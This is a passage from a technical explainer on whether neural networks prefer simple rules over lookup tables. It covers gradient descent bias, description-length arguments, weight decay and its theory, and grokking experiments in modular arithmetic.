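One way to fit the training data is to set each of the first four weights to 1 and the others to 0. This is a lookup table with one weight per example, and it predicts 0 for the held-out example. Gradient descent starting from zero finds a solution that relies mostly on the shared weight. All four training examples contribute to the shared weight's gradient, but only one contributes to the gradient of each of the first four weights, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. Training ends with the shared weight at 0.8 and the first four at 0.2 each, and the model predicts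 −0.8 for the held-out example, whose target is −1. If the shared feature is missing, as in the "random" dataset, gradient descent produces the lookup table because no other solution is available. The model has six weights in both cases, so its size doesn't determine which solution it learns.

The same example helps to explain the results on guess and check. Draw all six weights independently from a bell curve centred on zero, and accept the draw if all four training examples get the right sign. This requires $w_6$ to be larger than each of $-w_1,\dots,-w_4$. Since any of these five numbers is equally likely to be the largest, one draw in five passes. Getting the held-out example right as well means being the largest of six, which happens in one draw in six. Accepted draws are therefore right about the held-out example with probability (1/6)/(1/5), or 5/6. With m training examples of this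 kind, the probability is

$$\frac{m+1}{m+2}.$$

With four examples, random drawing already generalizes well, but gradient descent from zero does better because it always gets the sign right. With 300 examples, the gap nearly closes. Real networks are much more complicated, but the accuracies Pakman and colleagues report follow a similar course.

Starting weights matter here too. No training example has the fifth feature, so training never changes $w_5$. If gradient descent starts from random weights with a standard deviation of 1, the randomness left in $w_5$ and the shared weight gives the held-out example the wrong sign 23% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this almost never happens. Much of gradient descent's apparent preference for simple functions may therefore come from starting with small weights and changing them only as needed to fit the data.

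Chatterjee and Zielinski also propose taking the median of the examples' gradients instead of the average. In the toy model, a private feature matters to only one example in four, so its median gradient is zero and only the shared weight changes. The model then learns the rule when there is one and learns nothing from the random dataset. With ordinary averaging, weak gradients from individual examples still change the weights, and given enough steps they can fit any example that the shared pattern leaves out.

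This would make networks learn common patterns first and exceptions later, which Arpit and colleagues (2017) observed in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. Peleg and Hein summarize the result as networks learning simple patterns first, not just memorizing their data. In *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, Lai and Jin (2025) cite a related finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that a linear classifier can account for most of what a network has learned early in training. But a network that learns the pattern first can still learn the noise later. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels ended up fitting every label.

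### When complexity pays for itself

If training prefers simple functions, we would like to know how much accuracy it will give up for simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the problem of sending someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible, when the recipient already has the inputs. The message has two parts, a description of a model and the corrections needed where its predictions fall short. For N examples the expected length is

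$$L(p)+N\,\ell(p),$$

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and ℓ(p) the average number of bits per label that remain once the recipient has the model. A simple model has a small L and a complex, more accurate one a small ℓ. The complex model gives the shorter message once

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}}-\ell_{\text{complex}}}.$$

They tested this by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment they coloured the digits red or green so that the colour matched the label in 75% of images, while the shape always determined the label. Encoding a label takes 0.81 bits given the colour and, ideally, none given the shape. If the rule for shapes took 1,000 bits more to describe than the rule for colours, it would give the shorter total description after about 1,230 images. The trained networks did rely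 on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many.

A second experiment is a bigger problem for the view that data will favour rules over tables. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using shape alone could get at most 85% of them right. They also divided the images into two equal groups. Red meant a high label in one group and a low label in the other, which made colour useless on its own. Each image also had a watermark, a random pattern in one column of pixels at its edge, drawn from a set of 50 for its group. A network that memorized which group each of the 100 watermarks belonged to could combine this with the colour and get every label right, including the flipped ones.

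Networks relied on the shape of the digit when they had moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. Using the watermarks requires memorizing a lookup table with 100 rows, and networks learn it because each row applies to many images. When Marty and colleagues increased the number of watermarks, the switch required more data, as the formula predicts. Across all their experiments, predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually and often used both features for a while.

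The result depends on an unusual measure of simplicity. L(p) here is not the length of a program. To estimate it, Marty and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse its predictions were along the way than at the end of training:

$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)\bigr].$$

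Here $p_i$ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples, and $p_N$ is the final model. A feature counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples. So the experiments show that we can predict which of two features a network will use when both are present from how fast it learns each one separately. This is useful, but a function with a very short program could be slow to learn, and would then count as complex. The experiments also used a little weight decay and early stopping, so gradient descent may not be responsible for the whole effect.

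### Simple but wrong

The colour of the digits is an example of a *shortcut feature*, one that is easy to learn and predicts the label in the training data but is not reliably connected to it. Marty and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a network must classify birds as water birds or land birds. Most training photographs of water birds have water in the background, so the network can do well in training by detecting water, but it then fails on a duck standing in a field.

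Networks sometimes rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one would work better. Lai and Jin report an experiment in which Shah and colleagues gave networks two informative coordinates. One separated the classes with a single threshold, and the other required several. The networks relied on the single-threshold coordinate even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin.

A size argument would not rule out a shortcut like this, because a detector for water is far shorter than a table of photographs and gives the right answer for any number of ordinary pictures. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, the network's size and accuracy together show that it has found *some* regularity, but it may not be the one the tester intended. A stronger preference for simplicity would make this mismatch more likely, since a shortcut is often the simplest regularity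 available.

Ruling out a lookup table of the training labels also requires an upper limit on the program's length, which gradient descent's preference for simple functions doesn't provide. The smallest network that Pakman and colleagues studied had 75,958 one-bit weights. The labels of its 600 training images take about 2,000 bits, so the network had room for about 38 copies of that table, however training set the weights. A preference can only change how likely training is to produce a rule when a table would also fit. The size of that effect depends on the number of examples, the noise in their labels, the network's width and depth, the scale of its starting weights, and whether "simple" means compressible, insensitive to small changes in the input, or quick to learn.

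## Does weight decay favour short programs?

Programmers usually add a preference of their own to whatever gradient descent prefers. A common one is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,u_t .$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights after t steps, and $u_t$ is the update that training would make without weight decay (in plain gradient descent, the gradient of the loss). The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay removes a ten-thousandth of every weight at each step, so a weight with no other updates halves in about 6,900 steps.

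In plain gradient descent, the same rule comes from adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss L:

$$L(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

The gradient of the extra term is λw, so each step subtracts ηλw from the weight. A weight then stays large only if it lowers the loss by enough to offset the penalty on its square.

Language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales the update for each weight separately but leaves the decay term alone, so its weight decay is not equivalent to adding a squared-weight penalty to the loss. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW converges while using the whole dataset at every step, it satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum of the original loss, subject to no weight exceeding 1/λ in magnitude, where λ is the decay coefficient. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, which is loose because a typical starting weight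 in a layer with a thousand inputs is about 0.03.

### Small weights and short descriptions

A small number can take many digits to write down. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares 0.1, which is 1/10, with 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000. A penalty on squared weights is lower for the second number, though the second number takes longer to describe. Halving all the weights in one ReLU layer and doubling those in the next also changes the sum of squares, but leaves the function and the number of digits needed essentially the same.

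Abudy and colleagues tested whether the difference matters. They started with small networks that solve a task perfectly, such as predicting the next symbol in strings like aaabbb, which have as many b's as a's. An evolutionary search then altered each network at random and kept the versions that scored best on loss plus a penalty. With a penalty on squared weights, the description of the aaabbb network grew from 139 bits to 600, and its test loss rose to 11% above the best possible. With a penalty on description length, the network stayed at 139 bits.

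The squared penalty did better when the search could change only the weights. The aaabbb network then grew to 268 bits, compared with 385 without any penalty, and its test loss stayed near the optimum. On strings of balanced parentheses, the squared penalty did worse, with 408 bits compared with 355 without a penalty. The runs without a penalty had a ceiling on description length, which complicates the comparison. So in these small networks, the squared penalty was at best an unreliable way to get short descriptions.

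### Musat's theorem

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that small weights correspond to short programs under certain conditions. The main condition is that every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. Each weight is then either zero or at least δ in size, so it can no longer shrink towards zero while still storing information in its digits.

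The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers again and again and add one position to their context each time. Such a network can compute for as long as it needs without running out of memory, so it can imitate any Turing machine, an idealized computer with an unlimited tape. Let θ be the network's weights and $\|\theta\|_p^p=\sum_i|\theta_i|^p$, which for p = 2 is the sum of squares. Musat calls this quantity, minimized over all networks of any size that compute f, the neural complexity of f. For every p ≥ 1, this minimum in units of $\delta^p$, written $S_{\min}(f)$, satisfies

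$$S_{\min}(f)\;\sim\;K(f)\,/\log_2 K(f),$$

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the sign ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

Since $K/\log_2 K$ rises with K, ranking very complex functions by their smallest norm is nearly the same as ranking them by their shortest program. The formula gives a smallest norm of about 50,000 for a table of a million random bits and about 100 for a thousand-bit rule, though a thousand bits is probably too few for the formula to be accurate.

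The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Let S be the network's norm in units of $\delta^p$. Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to S, so the network has at most S non-zero weights. A unit whose incoming weights are all zero always outputs zero, so we can delete it. This leaves at most about S units, and no weight matrix needs more than S rows or columns.

We can now list the non-zero weights. Recording how many of them each row contains takes a number of bits proportional to S. Giving the column of each one takes $\log_2 S$ bits. We can write the value of a weight of size mδ as m marks, and because m is never more than $m^p$, all the values together also take a number of bits proportional to S. Adding a fixed program that rebuilds and runs the network gives

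$$K(f)\le S\log_2 S+O(S),$$

where O(S) stands for at most a constant times S. So when K(f) is large, S can't be much less than $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$.

The other half stores a program in a network. Take a matrix with b rows and b columns in which exactly k entries equal δ and the rest are zero. There are $\binom{b^2}{k}$ such matrices, which is at least $(b^2/k)^k$, so choosing one of them can record

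$$k\log_2\frac{b^2}{k}$$

bits. All the non-zero weights have the same value, and the information lies entirely in their positions. In a large, mostly empty matrix, each position carries many bits. For a program of n bits, Musat sets b to $n/(\log_2 n)^2$ and k to $n/\log_2(b^2/n)$, both rounded up to whole numbers. As n grows, k then approaches $n/\log_2 n$.

The network also has to read its own matrix. It keeps a row pointer and a column pointer. On each pass through the loop, it reads the entry they point to and advances the column pointer. After the last column, it moves the row pointer down by one. This takes about 11b extra weights, which become negligible compared with k for very large n. The network writes what it reads into its context. Another set of weights, the same for every program, decodes the text and runs it on the input, as a universal Turing machine would. The low-norm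 network in the proof is therefore an interpreter with a program stored as data.

### A program of a million bits

For n = 1,000,000, the leading formula $n/\log_2 n$ gives about 50,200 non-zero weights. Musat's choices give b = 2,518 and k ≈ 375,000, seven and a half times as many, and the reader adds about 27,700 more. Part of the excess comes from slack in the proof. A matrix with 4,200 rows would need only about 115,000 non-zero entries to store the program, plus 46,000 for the reader, but this total is still more than three times the formula's figure.

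The gap closes very slowly as programs get longer. With Musat's choices, k is still 2.1 times the leading formula for a program of a trillion bits, and comes within 10% of it only for programs of around $10^{113}$ bits. Precision also matters, because about 22,700 of the reader's weights have a size of 1, not δ. If δ is 1/8 and the norm is the sum of squares, each of these weights counts as 64 units. Together they add 1.45 million units, nearly four times the stored program's contribution. A better construction might reduce these overheads, but for programs of realistic length the theorem gives only a rough guide to the smallest norm.

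The construction also shows that a network's description length can differ from its stored size. The matrix for the million-bit program has 6.3 million entries, so even at one bit per weight it is six times the size of the program. The matrix's size grows nearly as the square of the program's length. A minimal norm therefore guarantees a short list of the network's weights, but the stored network can still be large enough to hold a lookup table.

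Musat also uses the short list to derive a limit on errors. With high probability, a network that fits all $m$ training examples has an error rate of at most roughly $S\log_2 S/m$ on new ones, plus smaller terms. The limit is useful only if there are more examples than bits in the network's description, much as a size argument needs more correct answers than a table could hold.

### What the theorem leaves open

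The result covers networks that loop and can compute anything a Turing machine can. Most transformers instead apply a fixed stack of layers to each token. Musat points out that letting such a model write out intermediate steps also makes it universal, and expects the theorem to hold for most universal looped designs with fixed-precision weights. But "fixed precision" here means evenly spaced values. Floating-point formats such as bfloat16 use a fixed number of bits to represent values that get closer together towards zero, so over a huge range a weight can shrink a thousandfold and keep all its significant digits.

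The theorem also describes only the best possible network, not the one that training finds. Gradient descent might stop at a network with a far larger norm than necessary. The theorem's minimum is also taken over networks of every size, which gradient descent can't search.

The strength of the penalty matters as well. Suppose we want the shortest two-part description of a dataset, as in Marty and colleagues' formula, but with the length of a program as the first part. The norm measures $K/\log_2 K$, so we have to multiply it by about $\log_2 K$ to recover K. Musat shows that minimizing the loss plus λ times the norm gives nearly the shortest total description if

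$$\lambda\sim\delta^{-p}\log_2 C,$$

where C is the length of that shortest description. Nobody knows C in advance, but only its logarithm matters. A million bits calls for λ of about 20 per unit of norm and a billion bits for about 30. This λ applies to the loss summed over all examples. Training usually averages the loss, so the matching penalty would have to weaken in proportion to the amount of data.

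Finally, the link may hold only for the minimum and not for typical networks. Solomonoff's universal prior gives each function a probability of about $2^{-K(f)}$. Musat asked whether drawing the weights of ever larger looped networks independently at random would produce a similar prior. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. Musat calls these negative results partial, because the networks in the first case might still favour short programs in some other way. The results contrast with the experiments on random networks without loops, where the most common functions were simple.

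### Circuits instead of programs

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) proved a related result for residual networks, which have no loops and whose layers each add a correction to the previous layer's output. Its measure of simplicity is circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function to within an error ε.

Jacot doesn't use the plain sum of squares. In simplified form, his measure multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the network's output f depends on it:

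$$R=\sum_i|\theta_i|\,\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}\right\| .$$

If we delete weights at random, but are more likely to keep the important ones, and scale up the remaining ones to compensate, we can keep about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ connections and change the output by only about ε. We can therefore prune a network with a small R to a small circuit. (The rigorous proof uses a more complicated version of R.) Conversely, we can turn a circuit into a network by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign. The resulting R is roughly proportional to the number of gates, with some adjustment for depth.

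Turning a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so a function that needs a thousand gates might end up with a million. Minimizing R guarantees only that the circuit has no more gates than the square of the smallest possible number, so it could still contain a large lookup table. Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only for functions whose intermediate steps are highly irregular. R also favours functions that change gradually with their input, and a short program's output needn't change gradually.

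Circuit size also differs from program length. A short program that runs for a long time needs a large circuit, because every step needs its own gates. Planning by search is an example, so Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training favours search would get less support from a preference for small circuits than from a preference for short programs. Like Musat, Jacot leaves open whether gradient descent finds the minimum, though he describes early results as promising.

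### What weight decay does in language models

Experiments suggest that weight decay often helps for reasons unrelated to simplicity. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers with the same weight decay strength λ but different learning rates, then lowered the learning rates to the same small value. The networks ended with the same training loss and the same sum of squared weights but different error rates on unseen images, so the final size of the weights can't explain the difference.

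D'Angelo and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, in nearly a single pass through its data. Even without weight decay, its loss was almost the same on training text and unseen text, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Yet weight decay lowered the *training* loss. They traced this to the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). They reproduced the whole loss curve without weight decay by adjusting the learning rate to match the effective rate of the run with weight decay throughout training. Weight decay also kept training stable in bfloat16, where runs without it broke down at a learning rate of 0.001.

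The length of the weights matters in this way because transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale a layer's numbers to a standard size. Doubling a whole weight matrix therefore often has little effect on the output, which depends mainly on the matrix's direction. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, call weight decay "puzzling" as a classical penalty in this setting, since shrinking such a matrix doesn't change the function. But shrinking it still affects training, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a small matrix more than that of a large one.

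A simplified calculation shows where this leads. Suppose the updates have length U, point at right angles to the weights on average, and are independent of one another. Each step then changes the squared length $R^2$ of the weights to about $(1-\eta\lambda)^2R^2+\eta^2U^2$. (R is now a length, not Jacot's measure.) Growth and decay balance when

$$R^2\approx\frac{\eta U^2}{2\lambda},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\frac{\eta U}{R}\approx\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

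The second expression is the angle by which each step turns the weights. In this model, the final length of the weights depends on the training settings, not on what the network has learned, so it can't measure the complexity of the learned function. Real gradients aren't pure noise, and real networks respond to scale to some extent. Even so, *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effective learning rate governs the loss to high precision.

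Wen and colleagues tested the idea by removing weight decay and holding the length of each main weight matrix at its starting value. This helped, although it should have hurt if language models benefited from shrinking weights. With models of 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more data to match the Muon optimizer with this change, compared with about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay.

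The effect of weight decay changes when a model sees the same text many times. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary language models with a billion weights, trained on 96 billion tokens with and without weight decay. When no text was repeated, weight decay didn't help, and models without it learned faster. When the data consisted of one billion tokens repeated 96 times, removing weight decay badly damaged performance on unseen text. At 3.6 bits per weight, such a model can hold 3.6 billion bits. If a token takes two bits, the repeated text needs about 2 billion bits and the varied text 192 billion. So weight decay helped only when a table of the training text would roughly fit in the model's weights.

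Other studies of repeated data had similar results. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens, repeated 8 to 16 times in the best runs. The best weight decay λ rose from 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights to 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion, far above the customary 0.1. Larger models were consistently better with this tuning, but without it the largest did worse than one less than half its size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay cut a measure of overfitting by about 70% on repeated data, but raised the loss at every computing budget when models saw each text once.

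This is the best evidence from language models that weight decay works against memorization, but it doesn't show that the models became shorter programs. Raising λ from 0.1 to 3.2 at the same learning rate also makes each step turn the weights nearly six times as far, by the formula above. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that in training with many passes, weight decay and a high learning rate together keep the updates noisy, and that this noise steers the network towards weights that can change slightly with little effect on its output. Such weights need fewer digits, so weight decay might shorten a network's description this way even if reducing the sum of squares contributes little. Kim and colleagues measured loss and test scores, which can't distinguish these explanations.

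Weight decay at ordinary strengths does not reliably prevent memorization. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted every random CIFAR10 label with weight decay switched on. The clearest cases of weight decay helping a network move from stored answers to a rule come from much smaller networks trained on problems such as modular arithmetic, where researchers can work out what the weights compute.

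## What does grokking show about tables turning into algorithms?

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, 0 follows 96, so 90 + 10 gives 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on some of the answers to such problems and tested them on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so a network could not use the number's digits and had to learn what each symbol meant from the equations that contained it.

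In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the 9,312 possible equations for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training equations right within a thousand steps. On the other half it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps, and it took almost a million to get nearly all of them right. They called this delayed rise in accuracy *grokking*.

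The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For one operation, when the training set held 25–30% of the equations, removing one percentage point made the median time to generalize 40–50% longer. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose almost together. For some operations, the networks memorized the training equations but did not generalize in the time allowed. With $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, this happened even when they had seen 95% of the equations.

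Judged only by a network's outputs, grokking looks like a lookup table turning into an algorithm. To check this, researchers had to work out what the network computes.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay (λ = 1). It began to answer unseen pairs correctly after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

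The network represents a number as a rotation, like turning the hand of a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. If the hand moves forward k marks for each unit of the number a, it turns through the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. Turning it for b as well brings it to $w_k(a+b)$. Full turns don't change where the hand points, just as multiples of 113 don't change the answer.

The network stores the position of the hand as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. To combine two rotations, it approximates the school identities

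$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb,$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\,\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\,\sin w_kb.$$

Its last layers then score every possible answer c. In effect, they turn the hand back by k marks for each unit of c and take the cosine of the remaining angle, $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$. They use a similar identity to compute this from the coordinates they already have. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

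A single dial would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For example, 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113. On a dial with k = 14, the wrong answer 9 is off by 8, which moves the hand 8 × 14 = 112 marks, almost a full turn, so 9 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the dial with k = 35, an error of 8 moves the hand almost half a turn from where it should be, so 9 scores −0.99. If all five dials counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

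Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by editing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing all frequencies except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the network did not depend on anything else.

Similar networks can learn different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that transformers like this one use three to eight frequencies, simpler networks use far more, and other training settings can produce a different mechanism.

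A rule can also be hard to recognize if we describe it in the wrong terms. When researchers broke down networks trained on modular *multiplication* into ordinary frequencies, the networks seemed to use all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^{2+3} = 3^5$, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the networks use only a few frequencies. So failing to find a rule in a network doesn't show that it contains a table.

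### Room for every answer

Nanda and colleagues' network has about 227,000 weights. It was trained on 3,830 pairs, and each answer takes $\log_2 113$, or 6.8, bits to store, so a table of all the answers takes about 26,000 bits. The network could store 31 such tables at 3.6 bits per weight, or nearly seven at the 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye measured for their small transformers.

The answers to all 12,769 possible pairs take only 87,000 bits, so the network could store them twice over even at the lower capacity figure. Its size therefore can't rule out a table, even if it answers every pair correctly. We know that it isn't a table of all the answers because training never supplied most of them, and because Nanda and colleagues found the rule in the weights. Something other than a lack of room must have led training to replace a table that already fitted the training data perfectly.

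### How the rule replaced the table

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they went back through the training run and measured the rule and the table separately. They kept only those frequencies in the outputs to see how well the rule did alone. To measure the table, they removed only those five and tested the remainder on the training pairs, which leaves memorized answers mostly intact because they are spread over many frequencies.

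For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rule grew steadily and training performance came to depend on it, but the loss on unseen pairs did not improve. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the sum of squared weights fell sharply, the memorized answers disappeared, and the loss on unseen pairs dropped.

So the rule developed alongside the table, not from it, over thousands of passes. The sudden improvement came when the table disappeared. Until then, the table's arbitrary outputs on unseen pairs presumably outweighed the rule's correct ones.

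### Why weight decay would favour the rule

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed a reason for the replacement. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the loss keeps falling as the right answer's lead grows, even after the classifier gets every training example right. Bigger scores usually require bigger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The paper calls a mechanism *efficient* if it produces large scores from small weights. If a network contains two mechanisms that both fit the training data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

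Grokking then requires one mechanism that generalizes and another that only memorizes, with the generalizing one more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough with a toy model that learns how strongly to weight two fixed mechanisms. The model produced the usual grokking curve even though both mechanisms were hard-coded lookup tables, one of which included the test answers. A grokking curve therefore doesn't prove that a network has found an algorithm; showing that requires examining the network's internals.

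The rule's advantage over the table should depend on the amount of training data. A rule for addition handles new training pairs without changing, so the weights it needs for a given score stay the same size, while a table needs extra weight for almost every new pair. The table should therefore be more efficient until the number of pairs passes some critical value, after which the rule should be. The strength of weight decay should not affect this value, because it penalizes both mechanisms at the same rate.

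Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random labels to get ones that only memorize, and on large datasets to get ones that only use the rule, checking that over 95% of the output of the latter came from the rule's frequencies. As predicted, when the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, but the networks using the rule didn't. Results varied a lot between runs, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

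Varma and colleagues also predicted that grokking could be reversed. They trained networks on all the pairs until they answered perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. The subset was consistent with the rule, and the networks already answered all of it correctly. But below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. They call this *ungrokking*, and found it on many other tasks. Accuracy varied with subset size in nearly the same way at different strengths of weight decay, as their account had predicted. Ungrokking is the best evidence for that account, because a general tendency of training to find rules would not explain why a network would lose one.

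They also looked for networks in which the two mechanisms were evenly matched. Of 200 runs near the critical size, at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, including one that got 83% right. The account allowed for this result but didn't strictly require it, because one mechanism could have dominated completely.

The critical size lets us compare efficiency with description length. Varma and colleagues put it somewhat below 1,500 pairs, whose answers take about 10,000 bits to store. In Python, the rule is `(a+b)%113`, which is nine characters or 72 bits. The network must also learn which symbol stands for which number, and there are 113! ways to assign them, which adds about 610 bits. Together, the rule and the assignment take as many bits as a table of roughly a hundred answers. If training always favoured the shorter description, it would switch to the rule at around a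 hundred pairs. Weight decay seems to need about ten times as many, so the size of the weights is a poor guide to program length in this network, despite the theoretical link between the two in looped networks.

### When memorizing is faster

Efficiency explains which mechanism wins in the end, but it doesn't explain why networks so often memorize first. Song and Ye treated this as a race. For each of many small transformers, they measured how many passes it took to learn division modulo a prime p from half of the possible pairs, and how many it took to memorize random data with the same number of bits. The time to memorize depended mainly on the share f of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

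$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12.1\,e^{11.1f}.$$

Filling a tenth of a network's capacity takes about 37 passes, and filling half takes about 3,100. The time to generalize also falls as networks get larger, but less steeply than the time to memorize. So small networks should find the rule before they memorize the data, while large ones should memorize first.

The smallest networks to get nearly all seen and unseen pairs right had slightly fewer weights than they would have needed to store the table at 0.785 bits per weight. Their size is therefore weak evidence that they weren't storing the whole table. This argument depends on how much training can store in practice, because at 32 bits per weight the networks could hold the table dozens of times over.

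Somewhat larger networks had room for the table but still didn't memorize it first. For p = 107, a network with 137,000 weights could hold nearly three copies of the table, but in at least one of its ten runs it generalized with no delay. By Song and Ye's fitted formulas, it needed about 200 passes to find the rule and over 600 to memorize the table.

Across ten primes, the network size at which delays began closely followed the size at which the two times crossed, although it was typically 32% smaller. The crossing size predicted the onset of delays better than the size at which the table first fits. From the formulas, Song and Ye expected that the two times would never cross for primes above about 168, so no network of any size would grok consistently. They found five networks that did grok consistently above that threshold, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

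Song and Ye's result is limited by their loose definition of grokking. They counted a network size as grokking if all ten runs had any delay, however short, and many of the delays near the boundary lasted only a few passes. By comparison, Power and colleagues' network took about a thousand times longer to generalize than to memorize. The crossing point also depends on how memorization is measured, because Song and Ye left dropout on, and switching it off would have made memorization look two to fourteen times faster.

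Morris and colleagues seem to report the opposite pattern. They trained language models on text datasets of different sizes and measured how many bits each model had stored about its own data, beyond what a larger model trained on much more text could already predict. This amount rose with dataset size until it reached the model's capacity, then fell. As the data outgrew the capacity, the loss on unseen text, which had been getting worse, also began to improve. They say that grokking begins when capacity is full, whereas in the arithmetic experiments generalization came while most of the capacity was still free.

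The two results are compatible. Morris and colleagues compared finished models trained on different amounts of text, whereas the arithmetic experiments followed a single network during training. The tasks also differ, because a network that has learned to add can predict every training label without memorizing any, but no rule predicts text that well. A language model with spare capacity can therefore always lower its training loss by memorizing more details. Reaching capacity can push a network towards general patterns, but a network with plenty of spare capacity may learn them too.

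### Does grokking need weight decay?

Power and colleagues' most famous run used no weight decay, so grokking does not require it. Varma and colleagues concede that this makes their account incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar but weaker bias, which would explain why grokking takes longer with less weight decay.

Weight decay clearly helps networks grok. In Power and colleagues' comparison of training methods, it more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most alternatives. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularization. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks with 384 combinations of settings. Nearly all of them grokked when the weight decay coefficient, λ, was at least 1, and fewer than 60% did when it was 0.1. Doubling the data made grokking about four times faster,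 while doubling the network's width made it only 1.2 times faster. Kataria suggests that the memorized solution is stable below a critical λ. But the runs stopped at 150,000 steps, and Power and colleagues' network would also have counted as not grokking if it had been stopped then.

Kataria also tracked the length of the weight vector in a sample of runs. In all 14 runs with a real delay, it fell between memorizing and generalizing, typically to 0.42 of its earlier value. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already used this length to explain grokking. They argue that networks fit their training data at almost any large length but generalize only within a middle range, so grokking is the time it takes to shrink into that range. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic. Varma and colleagues say the method produces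 grokking by starting training with very large weights. A long delay may therefore depend as much on the starting weights as on the task.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, claim to refute explanations based on shrinking weights, because their networks generalized without weight decay while their weights grew. However, each network learned partly by imitating another network that had already grokked a similar problem. With neither this teacher nor weight decay, the networks did not grok within 15,000 steps. The experiment shows that a network can learn a rule while its weights grow, but the teacher may have substituted for weight decay.

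Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, provide a cleaner case. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, with no teacher. It generalized after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and about 13,400 with it. But none of the six transformers they trained with weaker weight decay generalized within 25,000 steps. So the importance of weight decay depends on the network and the loss, and Varma and colleagues' account fits transformers better than it fits this simpler network.

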